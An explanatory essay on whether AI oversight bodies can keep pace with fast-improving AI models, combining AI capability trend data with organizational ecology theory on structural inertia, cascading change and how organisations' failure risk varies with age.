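# Can AI safety institutions adapt as fast as the technology they oversee?

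## What would it mean for an oversight body to keep up with AI?

AI oversight means testing AI systems, regulating them, setting technical standards for them and checking them inside the companies that build them. An oversight body is any organisation whose job is to do one of these things. Many of the bodies that oversee the most advanced models began work in 2023 or later, and those models change within months.

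Sociologists have long asked whether organisations can change that quickly. Organizational ecology, a branch of sociology that took shape in the 1970s, studies how populations of organisations change as their members form, change and die. Its best-known claim is that established organisations tend towards structural inertia, meaning that their core changes much more slowly than their surroundings, so most adaptation comes from new organisations replacing old ones.

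### Who oversees AI, and what they can compel

Public bodies that oversee AI have unequal powers. A regulator enforces law. The European Commission, for instance, can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose AI models and fine those that break the EU's AI Act. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models, usually without power to enforce rules. One such body, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has evaluated the most capable systems since November 2023 in areas relevant to national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI can publish its findings and advise ministers, but it cannot order a company to hold back a model.

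Standards bodies, like the International Organization for Standardization or the European committees CEN and CENELEC, write technical documents on topics such as how to assess a system's risks or log its behaviour. They cannot directly compel anyone to follow these documents, but they have influence because laws and contracts refer to their work. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the law that the standard supports, which is why it matters that the European standards for AI are late.

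Company safety teams test models before release and draft the company's own safety rules. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. Such a framework describes how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Most of these commitments remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law. Where no law applies, a safety team can compel only what the company's executives allow.

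The oversight bodies that know the most about AI systems are not the ones with the most power over them. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues point out that much of this never reaches outsiders. The leading companies also run internal systems more capable than those available to the public. A company safety team is therefore likely to notice a change early but have weak means of forcing a response, while a regulator can force a response but learns of the change late.

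### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the gap between the speed of a technology and the speed of the law and institutions that govern it. The idea has roots in David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which argued that people can still steer a technology early in its life, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, steering has become slow and expensive, partly for political reasons. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with a stake in keeping a technology in use gather around it and obstruct control.

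According to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, Collingridge saw more promise in keeping decisions about technology flexible or reversible than in improving government forecasting. Governments could then still do something about problems they discovered late. The essay notes the risk that the harm may already have happened by then.

Collingridge's regulator lacks knowledge, and would be stuck even if it could pass a rule overnight. Lawyers who later took up the subject complained instead that law is slow even when the knowledge exists. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) collected evidence that science and technology had sped up while legislatures, agencies and courts had slowed down. Gary Marchant's own chapter gives an example from US air pollution law. Congress tied a set of compliance requirements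 to the ozone standard of the day, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Once the standard changed, enforcing the old requirements as written would have been absurd. This happened without any scientific surprise, because the drafters had written as if circumstances would not change. Marchant thinks the existing legal framework as a whole rests on that assumption.

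His remedies include faster rule-making, compulsory periodic reviews, rules that state principles instead of detailed prescriptions, and sunset clauses, which end a rule or a body on a set date unless someone renews it. Most of these are ways to write or revise rules. They work only if an organisation has the staff and the will to use them, and organizational ecology gives reasons to doubt that it will.

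Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The technology can therefore change while the law is being drafted. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", similar to Collingridge's, in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A faster oversight body would shorten the drafting but would still have to decide on thin evidence.

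### How fast AI is moving

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of AI's present pace. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Human professionals had already completed every project, taking a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. AI agents, meaning models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, received the same brief and files. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

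In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 41.3%, according to the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%.

Other tests suggest that AI's abilities are more modest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. The two results are compatible, since a model can satisfy a client on two projects in five and still fall short of what an employer expects. But an oversight body that tracked only one of them would get a rather different picture of AI's abilities depending on which it chose.

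A percentage is also a poor measure of growth because it stops at 100. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is about four doublings in 13 months, which leaves room for only one more. Researchers who want a growth rate often use time horizons instead. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explains the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures, and uses the curve to find the task length at which the agent has a given chance of success, such as 50% or 80%. This time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended, and it applies mainly to software tasks.

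On this measure, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 131 days for models since 2023, compared with roughly 197 days over the whole series. AISI has done similar work on cybersecurity tasks. It estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

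### The update cycle

An update cycle is the time a body needs to notice a change, decide on a response and put it into force. Let the cycle last T months. If a capability doubles every d months, then within one cycle it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

With T = 24 and d = 6, the length of the tasks models can handle doubles four times, a 16-fold increase. If models could handle one-hour tasks when the body first took notice, they can handle sixteen-hour tasks when its response takes effect.

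The table below applies the formula to several cycle lengths. The doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months are AISI's two estimates for cybersecurity, and AISI derives the 4.2-month figure from METR's software tests.

| Update cycle (T) | d = 8 months | d = 6 months | d = 4.7 months | d = 4.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 4 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 24 months | 8 | 16 | 34 | 53 |
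| 36 months | 23 | 64 | 202 | 380 |

Because T/d is an exponent, errors in d have a large effect on estimated growth. After only three months, AISI revised its estimate of d from 8 months to 4.7, which raised the implied growth within a two-year cycle from 8-fold to about 34-fold. A body that wants to face no more than one doubling per cycle needs T to be no longer than d. At the rates in the table, it would have four to eight months in total to notice a change, decide on a response and enforce it. Few legislatures could act that quickly, though a company revising its own test protocol might.

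The formula understates the lag in one respect. A rule that takes effect in month 24 is based on what the body knew in month 0. If the next cycle begins only in month 24, the old rule stays in force until month 48. With d = 6, the capability has grown 256-fold since month 0 by then. Overlapping cycles reduce this lag, and so does writing rules that allow for forecast growth.

The noticing stage can also become harder as models improve. A METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, which is short, but evaluators run out of difficult tasks. The longest task in AISI's cybersecurity suite takes an expert 12 hours. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. Reaching 12 hours would take about five and a half doublings, or a little over two years at 4.7 months each, but by the following spring Claude Mythos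 Preview was completing all six of the suite's longest tasks every time. Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI has few human timings for them. Still, METR reached the same limit in May 2026, when it marked its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

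The formula applies only to duties that depend on what models can do, and even there, a sixteen-fold increase in task length does not mean sixteen times the danger. Many duties hardly depend on capability. Requirements to document how a company trained and tested a model, report incidents, and protect employees who warn the authorities make as much sense for next year's model as for this year's. Bengio and colleagues list all three among the current practices of risk governance. A body with a three-year cycle could administer them competently. It would do much worse with a list of dangerous capabilities to test for, or with a threshold of training compute, because these have to be revised as models change. How fast a body must move therefore depends partly on what legislators or executives have asked it to do.

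### Survival, change and performance

Whether an oversight body survives, whether it changes and whether it does its job well are separate questions, but the word "adaptation" is easily used for all three. A testing institute could survive for decades while running the same tests, even as new models make them outdated. It could change its name, remit and leadership every year without testing any better. It could also do excellent work and still lose its budget after an election.

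Survival is the easiest of these to observe, since founding and closing dates are usually on public record. Change can be traced through statutes, staff lists and published policies, although someone has to decide which changes count. Performance is much harder to measure because it depends on harms that did not happen. The evidence is particularly thin for AI. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world, which they attribute partly to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. Because survival is easier to measure than performance, much of the statistical research on organisations counts foundings and deaths. Those counts are useful, but a low death rate among oversight bodies would not show that they are effective.

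A body that no longer fits its task can be reformed, replaced or terminated. *Reform* changes the body but keeps its legal identity and most of its staff. *Replacement* ends the body and transfers its function to another. *Termination* ends the body, whether or not its function continues elsewhere, so every replacement includes a termination.

If a government renames its AI institute and narrows its remit but keeps the legal entity and the staff, it has reformed the institute, however dramatic the announcement. If it closes the institute and hands model testing to another agency, it has replaced it. If it closes the institute and nobody tests models afterwards, it has terminated the institute without replacing it. Some cases will fall between these, for example when a new agency inherits nearly all of the old one's staff. The distinction matters because reform is one organisation adapting,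 whereas replacement is part of selection, in which a population of organisations changes because some close and others appear.

Researchers describe such endings with a *hazard rate*, the chance that a surviving body ends within the next period, usually a year. If the yearly hazard h stays constant, the share of bodies that survive n years is (1 − h)^n. At a hazard of 1.5%, 93% survive five years and 86% survive ten. At 10%, 59% survive five years and 35% survive ten. Half of the bodies would be gone after about 46 years at the lower rate and in less than seven at the higher one. Real hazards often vary with a body's age, so these figures give only a rough sense of scale.

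A *hazard ratio* is the factor by which a characteristic multiplies the hazard rate. If bodies without their own statute had a hazard ratio of 2 compared with bodies that have one, their yearly chance of ending would be twice as high. The effect on survival depends on the baseline hazard, so the ratio alone gives little idea of how many bodies will be left. Doubling a yearly hazard of 1.5% lowers five-year survival from 93% to 86%, while doubling a hazard of 10% lowers it from 59% to 33%.

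At a hazard rate of 1.5% a year, about 3% of oversight bodies end before completing a two-year update cycle. At 10% a year, the share rises to 19%, so roughly one response in five would never come into force unless a successor finished the work.

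## Why would a reliable organisation be slow to change?

Organisational ecologists argue that long update cycles come with qualities people want in an organisation, above all reliability, so they can occur even when managers are diligent and well informed. If this is right, the oversight bodies that the public has most reason to trust may struggle to keep up with a fast-changing technology.

In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed models of competition and selection to explain how organisations are structured, because they thought the pressures against structural change were strong. Most researchers in the 1970s instead explained an organisation's structure as the result of leaders watching their surroundings and adapting to them. George (2002), who profiled the field for Stanford's business school, reports that Hannan distrusted his colleagues'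 focus on large, dominant firms and wondered why so many organisations failed if they could reshape themselves easily.

Hannan and Freeman identified internal and external pressures that make an organisation slow to change. Internally, it has sunk money into equipment and specialised staff, its leaders receive incomplete information, and any reorganisation leaves some people worse off, who resist at once, while the benefits come later. Externally, it faces legal barriers and risks losing legitimacy if it abandons its familiar role.

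Hannan and Freeman's first article started from the observation that organisations change slowly and concluded that selection must account for much of the change in organisational populations. Their second, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), reversed the argument and derived this inertia from selection.

### Inertia as a by-product of reliability

Hannan and Freeman start from the reasons for having organisations at all. A loose group of skilled people can sometimes do a job better or more cheaply, but an organisation can repeatedly produce work of much the same quality (reliability) and document how it used its resources and reached its decisions (accountability). They assumed that modern societies reward both qualities, so that organisations lacking them are more likely to die.

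Reliability and accountability both depend on a structure that stays nearly the same from day to day. Staff must know their roles, files must be where the rules put them, and a new recruit must be able to take over a colleague's work. Hannan and Freeman called this reproducibility. But what reproduces a structure also makes it hard to change, because people have trained for their roles and outsiders have come to rely on them. Selection favours reliable and accountable organisations, so over time the survivors are disproportionately those that resist change.

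An institute that tests AI models, for example, would have to run the same test in the same way each year to compare this year's model with last year's. To defend an unwelcome finding against the developer, it would have to show who ran the test and which procedure they followed. These practices would make the institute more credible, but they would also give it more to rewrite when the technology changes. If it rewrote its procedures every month, it could adapt quickly, but nobody could tell whether a change in its results came from the models or the procedures.

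On this account, inertia is a side effect of doing something well. An inert organisation is not necessarily a good one, because selection reflects what worked in past conditions. The argument also depends on someone withholding money or support from unreliable organisations. Customers roughly do this to firms, but a legislature may keep an agency going for reasons other than reliability, so the evidence on public agencies needs separate treatment.

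### Slow compared with what?

Hannan and Freeman measured inertia relative to how fast an organisation's surroundings change, so by their measure the same organisation can be flexible in one field and inert in another.

An organisation that needs two years to change its core, and starts only once its surroundings have shifted, is out of step for two years after each shift that calls for a new core. If such shifts come every ten years, it fits its surroundings 80% of the time. If they come every three years, it fits only a third of the time. If they come every two years, it never fits, because each reorganisation ends just as the next shift makes it obsolete. The same organisation, with the same staff, budget and procedures, might therefore seem adaptable as an inspectorate of passenger lifts but far too slow as an evaluator of AI models.

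Cutting the reorganisation to one year would raise the fit from a third to two thirds if shifts came every three years, but would not improve it if they came every year.

These figures assume that the body cannot predict a shift. It could start early if it had a forecast, but would prepare for the wrong future if the forecast was bad. Hannan and Freeman thought that under great uncertainty, whether an attempt to adapt turns out to help might be close to random. They also compared how quickly an existing organisation can reorganise with how quickly a new one can be founded. If a government can set up a new testing body in six months, two years is a long time to spend converting an old one.

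It is unclear how often AI will force a safety institution to change its core. A new model may require only new test questions, or it may require different staff, equipment and legal powers.

### From core to periphery

In 1984 Hannan and Freeman named four core features and ranked them roughly from hardest to easiest to change. The table lists them in that order, followed by the periphery, with invented examples from an AI testing institute.

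| Feature | Meaning | Possible change in a testing institute |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The stated goals that win an organisation legitimacy and support | From publishing research on risks to licensing models |
| Form of authority | How the organisation governs its members and what it offers them in return | From scientists' own judgement to sign-off by a ministry |
| Basic technology | The equipment, infrastructure and skills that do the work | From written questions to simulated computer networks that AI agents attack |
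| Public served | Whom the organisation works for and how it attracts resources | From ministers to developers who pay for tests |
| Periphery | Organisation charts, particular dealings with outsiders | A new reporting line or a fresh set of questions |

Their example was a university. Lecturers replace textbooks all the time and nobody minds. Peripheral changes like this meet less resistance because they don't affect the university's identity or how it divides money among departments. Replacing a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training would be extraordinarily difficult because it would affect both.

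A technical advance can turn a peripheral task into a core one. An institute can add harder questions to a test suite without otherwise changing. But once models act as agents over many hours, testing them may require kinds of engineers and computing infrastructure the institute has never had. It would then be changing its basic technology, even if its managers still described the work as updating the tests.

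Hannan and Freeman also held that changing an organisation's core is dangerous. They built on the liability of newness, the higher death rate of young organisations. *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990) recounts the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's 1965 explanation that members of a new organisation have to learn their roles and how to work together, while outsiders already have ties to established competitors. Hannan and Freeman added that structures become more reproducible with age, which makes older organisations both safer and more inert. In their account, an attempt to change the core undoes much of this safety by breaking up routines and unsettling outside relationships, so the organisation faces something like the death risk of a new one. The attempt itself raises the risk, even when the planned structure would have been better.

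Suppose, for illustration, that a new body has a 10% chance of ending in its first year, then 8%, 6%, 4% and 2% in the following four. About 73% of such bodies survive all five years, compared with 93% of established bodies with a steady 1.5% chance of ending each year. If core change exposes an established body to the same risks as a new one, its chance of surviving five years falls by about 20 percentage points. The change improves its odds of survival only if staying put would push its yearly chance of ending above roughly 6%.

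Core change can therefore be the sensible choice when conditions have shifted sharply. Ecologists accept this, George notes, but they worry that the disruption often destroys the organisation before the benefits arrive. If an oversight body's budget is secure, its own hazard may stay at 1.5% however outdated its tests become. Its leaders would then be prudent to leave the core alone, and the public would bear the consequences.

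Hannan and Freeman expected large organisations to be slower to change, because their leaders must delegate and rely on formal procedure. Large organisations also have reserves to carry them through a reorganisation. A team of ten can change its methods in a week, but may not survive if two people who dislike the change leave. Small organisations should therefore attempt core change more often and collapse more often in the attempt, so the net effect of size is unclear.

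The prediction about complexity is firmer. When units depend heavily on one another, changing one forces changes in others, so reorganising takes longer and the organisation stays vulnerable for longer.

### How one change sets off others

Nearly two decades later, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll turned this last point into a mathematical model in *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003). They now called the list of four core features ad hoc. It gave researchers little guidance, and they had been claiming a very wide variety of features as core. Hannan and his colleagues proposed to judge a change by its consequences instead. A change is significant if it puts other parts of the organisation in breach of the rules they work under, and if repairing those breaches forces still more changes. They called the whole sequence a cascade.

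The model treats an organisation as a set of units, some of which constrain others. When one unit changes its structure, each unit directly beneath it has a probability p of no longer conforming. A unit that repairs a breach may cause further breaches below it, again with probability p. The expected number of breaches is

c = p × (direct links) + p² × (two-step paths) + p³ × (three-step paths) + …

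where the links and paths run downwards from the unit that started the cascade. Hannan and colleagues call c the unit's centrality. If a typical repair takes m months, the expected total time spent reorganising is m × c. They call m the organisation's viscosity, by analogy with the difference between stirring honey and stirring water.

Imagine an oversight body with three units: one sets danger thresholds, one builds tests and one writes reports. Let p be 0.5 and m be 4 months, and suppose the threshold unit makes a change.

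| Who constrains whom | Expected breaches | Expected total repair time |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds constrain tests, tests constrain reports | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 3 unit-months |
| Thresholds constrain tests and reports separately | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 4 unit-months |
| Thresholds constrain both, and tests also constrain reports | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 5 unit-months |

A unit-month is one month of reorganisation in one unit, so a total in unit-months can differ from the calendar time taken. When the thresholds constrain the other two units separately, both can make their repairs at the same time. In the simple chain, the report writers must wait for the testers. The tangled arrangement in the bottom row can disrupt the report writers twice, perhaps while they are still dealing with the original breach.

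Tighter coupling makes the problem much worse. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the tangled body can expect 2.61 breaches and more than ten unit-months of repairs. Hannan and colleagues call the average of c over all units "intricacy". It measures how prone the organisation is to long cascades, wherever a change begins.

Some breaches come from rules that everyone has forgotten. An institute might have a rule that an outside committee must approve any test involving hazardous biological material. The rule has no effect while the institute runs no such tests. When a new threshold requires one, staff discover that the committee no longer exists.

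Hannan and colleagues assume that units miss more opportunities while they are reorganising, that organisations which miss more opportunities accumulate fewer resources, and that organisations with fewer resources have a higher death rate. On these assumptions, the added risk of death rises with the product of intricacy and viscosity. They recall that Hewlett-Packard's chief executive urged units to "keep the plane flying" before a spin-off, because early pilots sometimes crashed while absorbed in a warning light. For an oversight body, the missed opportunities would include models it failed to examine while its staff were settling reporting lines.

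The proofs show that these conclusions follow from the assumptions, not that organisations behave this way. The model assumes a single value of p for every pair of units and a single expected repair time, which Hannan and colleagues acknowledge are simplifications. It also predicts that the death rate climbs throughout a reorganisation, whereas empirical studies generally find that it jumps when a change begins and then falls. Hannan and colleagues suspect the findings differ because the studies record one change and miss the cascade that follows. They may be right, but testing this would require studies that follow whole cascades.

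General Motors shows how hard the theory can be to test. The company adopted a decentralised structure in 1920, and its later head Alfred Sloan wrote that nobody could have deduced the eventual details from the original plan. That sounds like a cascade, yet General Motors went on to dominate its industry. Sloan partly credited large mistakes by competitors, including Ford, and Hannan and colleagues infer that these rivals were probably suffering from reorganisations of their own. This is plausible, but if analysts can explain every success by assuming that rivals were in trouble, no single case will count against the theory.

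### Why leaders start changes they cannot afford

The same theorists argue that sensible leaders still start damaging cascades because they cannot see all the connections between their units. The theorists call this opacity and measure it as the difference between the average number of breaches a change will cause and the number its initiators can foresee.

If the threshold unit in the simple chain does not know that tests constrain reports, it will expect 0.5 breaches and budget two unit-months. The true expectation is 0.75 breaches and three unit-months, both 50% higher. The overrun is likely to be larger still, because staff cannot plan for surprises or deal with them alongside the other repairs. The unit may therefore make a change that would have been worth two unit-months of work but is not worth three.

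Local culture can also slow change. If staff think a new arrangement is morally wrong, they fight it harder, and managers often mistake their objections for technical ones.

The theorists see both problems in the collapse of Barings, a British bank, in 1995. Its securities business had grown up almost autonomously, and in the early 1990s Barings began to merge it with the bank, allowing three years for the work. Reporting lines became confused. In Singapore the trader Nick Leeson was settling his own trades, and it was unclear whether his local managers or a distant product group supervised him. His losses bankrupted the bank. He was to blame for them, but the reorganisation helps to explain why nobody stopped him. One case cannot establish the theory, but it illustrates a danger peculiar to organisations that control others or themselves, which is that their checks may not work while they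 are rebuilding them.

*The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2004) extends the argument from single organisations to populations. Its main theorem is that median inertia rises over time in a population that no new organisations enter. Organisations that change their structure readily also start more damaging cascades of change, so more of them fail and the more resistant ones remain. This selection for inertia is stronger where organisations are intricate and opaque. Flexibility is more dangerous when leaders are short-sighted, because a flexible organisation will then begin many changes it should have avoided.

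A strongly restrictive culture weakens this selection, according to the same article. Where the culture is less restrictive, the theorem is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect AI oversight by making it thorough. Specialised units, layers of review and confidential information all have good justifications, but they also make a body more intricate and harder for its own leaders to understand.

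### Can leaders steer instead?

Many organisation theorists never accepted that leaders have so little power to change their organisations. According to *Central perspective and debates in organization theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983), the field's main disputes include whether organisational forms change through internal adaptation or environmental selection, and whether managers create organisational life or merely live with its constraints.

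In 1972 the British scholar John Child argued that the people who hold power in an organisation choose its structure, have some say over which environment it works in, and decide what level of performance is good enough. He called this strategic choice. The director of an AI institute, for instance, might narrow its work to cyberattacks, where its staff are strong, instead of trying to follow every risk.

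David Teece, Gary Pisano and Amy Shuen made a related case in 1997 with the concept of dynamic capabilities, a firm's ability to rebuild its skills and resources as conditions change. The concept bears on the weakest step in the inertia argument, the assumption that reproducible structures resist change. An organisation can reproduce a procedure for revising itself as faithfully as any other. A testing institute that retires a third of its tests every quarter, under fixed rules and with a public record, would be reliable and accountable even though its tests kept changing.

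Some firms have seemed to change continuously. Brown and Eisenhardt (1997) wrote in *The art of continuous change* that rapid, continuous change was part of the culture at Intel, Wal-Mart, 3M, Hewlett-Packard and Gillette, and that it was crucial to survival in industries with short product cycles.

Ecologists can reasonably reply that a list of successful firms does not show that constant change helps, because it leaves out the firms that changed constantly and failed. Launching a product also does not necessarily change a company's core, since a company that has always lived by developing new products is repeating its central routine when it develops another. Wal-Mart is cited on both sides of the argument. George counts it among the newcomers that displaced Montgomery Ward and Sears, as an example of industries adapting while old firms fade. The two descriptions of Wal-Mart can both be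 true, so its case does not settle the dispute.

To tell whether organisations adapt or are replaced by better ones, researchers would have to follow a whole population through a change in its surroundings, including the organisations that closed. Suppose 10 of 100 testing bodies can evaluate AI agents competently today, and 60 of 100 can in ten years. Adaptation explains the improvement if most of the additional 50 are old bodies that retrained and reorganised, while selection explains it if most are new bodies that replaced old ones. Researchers would also need to compare bodies that attempted core change with similar bodies that did not, counting abandoned attempts and dating each attempt from its start. Organisations often attempt drastic change when they are already in trouble, so the comparison must allow for this to avoid blaming the change for closures that would have happened anyway.

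The adaptation view predicts that in a fast-moving field, organisations that change their core will outlive comparable ones that don't. Structural inertia theory predicts that they will be less likely to survive, at least during the reorganisation. Both views allow that leaders readily change the periphery, so evidence of busy managers and new organisation charts would not favour either view.

Selection also needs many new organisations, most of which fail. George cites a study that counted 3,845 attempts to start a car company in the United States, of which only 11% reached production. A country usually has one AI safety institute, and no government would found dozens in the hope that a good one survives.

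Replacing organisations and changing them from within may also both be too slow. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, a 2017 introduction to a journal issue, points out that founding, failure and internal change all take time, so the organisations that exist at any moment may not suit their conditions. If 1.5% of organisations fail each year, only 14% of existing ones will be gone in ten years. If the rest cannot change their core in time, most of the population will be out of date for much longer than any single reorganisation would take.

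## Do organisations become less adaptable as they age?

Structural inertia theory holds that organisations become both safer and more inert with age. The theory does not establish which effect matters more for survival, so researchers have used records of newspapers, airlines, breweries and lenders to study how the failure rate changes with age.

### Four ways age could matter

Ecologists describe four patterns and call each one a liability.

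Stinchcombe argued that organisations face the highest risk of failure when they are founded and that this risk falls as they age, a pattern he called the liability of newness. Singh and Lumsden judged that most of the evidence supported it.

According to the "liability of adolescence" theory, few organisations die at first because founders usually provide money, goodwill and their own commitment, which can keep even a poor performer alive for a while. Deaths rise as these resources run out, reach a peak, and then decline among the organisations that have learned to support themselves. By this reasoning, an agency with a guaranteed three-year budget would be in most danger in its fourth year.

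The liability of obsolescence arises when an organisation's environment changes but the organisation keeps doing what it was good at. Its risk of failure starts to rise late in life, and how late depends on how fast the environment changes.

*Organizational Ecology*, a short reference entry, attributes the liability of senescence to the growth of bureaucracy. Rules, committees and precedents accumulate, each perhaps sensible when introduced, until the organisation spends much of its effort on its own administration. Its risk of failure then rises with age even if nothing outside it has changed.

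The yearly hazards below are invented, but they give the shape of each curve.

| Liability | Year 1 | Year 4 | Year 10 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newness | 12% | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| Adolescence | 2% | 12% | 5% | 3% |
| Obsolescence, fast-changing field | 3% | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| Obsolescence, unchanging field | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Senescence, either field | 3% | 4% | 6% | 10% |

Obsolescence and senescence are hard to tell apart within a single fast-changing industry, because both make the risk of failure rise in old age. To distinguish them, a researcher would need to compare fields that change at different speeds. The difference matters because cutting red tape should help a senescent organisation, but would only help an obsolete one do the wrong job faster.

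### How obsolescence can follow success

One organisation can pass through several of these patterns in turn. Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos, in *Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age-Dependence in Organizational Life Chances*, built a model in which every organisation holds a stock of capital, meaning money, materials and social support. In each period

new capital = old capital + expected net inflow + luck

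and the organisation dies when its capital reaches zero. The inflow comes from an audience, which may consist of customers, employees or political constituents, and it depends on how appealing the organisation is compared with its rivals.

In the model, an organisation's appeal depends on how well its offer fits what the audience wants and how well it delivers that offer. Delivery improves with practice, but fit limits how much appeal even perfect delivery can achieve. The audience's tastes drift, and the organisation becomes less able to follow them as it ages. Le Mens and colleagues date the onset of obsolescence from the age at which the organisation's maximum speed of adaptation falls permanently below the speed of drift.

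An organisation's risk of failure does not necessarily rise when it loses the ability to keep up. Its delivery may still be improving fast enough to hide its worsening fit with its environment, so it can look healthier each year for some time afterwards.

How an organisation's risk of failure changes with age depends on how it starts. If it takes in more than it spends from the beginning, the risk falls and later rises. If it loses capital at first but breaks even in time, the risk rises and falls in its early years, then rises again as it becomes obsolete. If tastes change before it breaks even, the risk rises in youth and again in old age, with no firm prediction for the years between. Le Mens and colleagues expect this last pattern in turbulent industries with high fixed costs and heavy investment in specialised knowledge, such as video games and microprocessors. They expect little obsolescence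 among churches or local bank branches.

An organisation can become obsolete even if its rivals do not improve, so the risk would also apply to a body with no competitors, as a national regulator often is.

Le Mens and colleagues fitted the model to American data on 929 brewpubs, which sell their beer where they brew it, and 553 microbreweries. The brewpubs began to accumulate capital at 3.9 years of age and to lose it at 12.6. For the microbreweries, the estimate of obsolescence was too imprecise to be informative. The brewpub result fits the theory, since American beer drinkers' habits were changing a lot. But the brewpubs operated mostly between 1980 and 1997, and only those open by about 1984 could have reached 12.6 years in that time, so the estimate of the late downturn probably rests on few brewpubs.

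### Why controlling for size changes the answer

In many populations of organisations, the death rate falls with age. Weak organisations die first, so the rate can fall even if no individual organisation becomes safer as it ages.

Suppose half the organisations in a cohort are sturdy, with a 2% chance of dying each year, and the other half are frail, with a 20% chance. In the first year 11% of the cohort dies. By the eleventh year most of the frail organisations have gone and the death rate is about 4%, although no organisation has become any safer. Even if every organisation's risk rose by a tenth of a percentage point a year, the cohort's death rate would still fall from 11% to about 5% over the same period.

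Daniel Levinthal raised this problem in 1991. As Le Mens and colleagues recount, a standard statistical model of one population suggested a liability of newness, meaning that the risk of failure fell with age. Levinthal's model, which allowed for the early loss of weak organisations, suggested from the same records that the risk rose with age. Selection may not fully explain the liability of newness, though. Singh and Lumsden mention a 1988 analysis in which Hannan allowed for unmeasured differences between organisations and still found that the risk fell with age.

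Researchers can make a rough correction by comparing organisations of the same size. Drawing on two reviews of the field, Le Mens and colleagues report that among old organisations, the risk of failure tends to fall with age when a study ignores changes in size and to rise with age when it accounts for them, although results vary across studies. They explain this by treating size as a proxy for accumulated capital. Small organisations tend to fail early, which raises the average size of the survivors and makes age look protective.

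An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose each year of age multiplies the hazard by 1.03 and each doubling in size multiplies it by 0.8. After ten years, the hazard will be 14% lower for an organisation that doubles in size every five years and 34% higher for one that never grows. The uncorrected trend describes the growing organisation, which may well be typical of firms. For an oversight body with a fixed headcount, the 34% rise is more relevant.

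Barron, West and Hannan (1994), in *A Time to Grow and a Time to Die*, studied growth and mortality among New York City's credit unions (lenders owned by their members) from 1914 to 1990, a period long enough for some to grow old. Le Mens and colleagues count the study among the best evidence against the assumption that organisations keep performing better as they age.

Airlines fit the pattern less well. *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) followed 136 US carriers from 1962 to 1985, during which 62 failed. When the analysis accounted for size, larger airlines failed less often and age made no difference to the failure rate. Kelly and Amburgey urge caution about the age result because they lacked information on airlines founded before 1926.

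The evidence therefore supports the liability of newness well as a description of death rates, but less well as a claim about what ageing does to an individual organisation. The evidence that old age is dangerous is strongest for organisations that are old and still small. *Organizational Ecology* cites a later review by Joel Baum and Andrew Shipilov, which concluded that research had conclusively supported only a few of the field's concepts. That is a reason for some caution about all four curves.

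### Do older firms fall behind the frontier?

Death rates can miss a slow decline, so *Aging, obsolescence, and organizational innovation* (Sørensen and Stuart, 2000) instead used patents to study what semiconductor and biotechnology firms produced.

Older firms patented at a higher rate than younger firms of the same size. Their patents also relied more on their own earlier work, built on older areas of technology and had less influence on later inventions. Sørensen and Stuart think the same routines explain both results. Practice makes a firm more productive at what it already does and draws it further into that area, while the rest of the field moves to other areas.

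Anyone judging these firms by their output would have thought they were adapting well. An oversight body could mislead its funders in the same way if each year it published more tests of the kind that mattered three years ago.

The biotechnology sample consisted of 237 specialised firms from a 1988 directory and covered patents granted from 1987 to 1994. In *Age-Related Structural Inertia*, Hannan, Le Mens and Pólos (2015) went back to the 61 firms that already had patents or pending applications when the period began, and measured how fast each firm moved through the space of possible technologies. They recorded which of 2,458 technical subclasses each patent drew on. The distance between two patents was the number of subclasses on which they differed, and a firm's speed in a given year was the average distance between its new portfolio and its old one.

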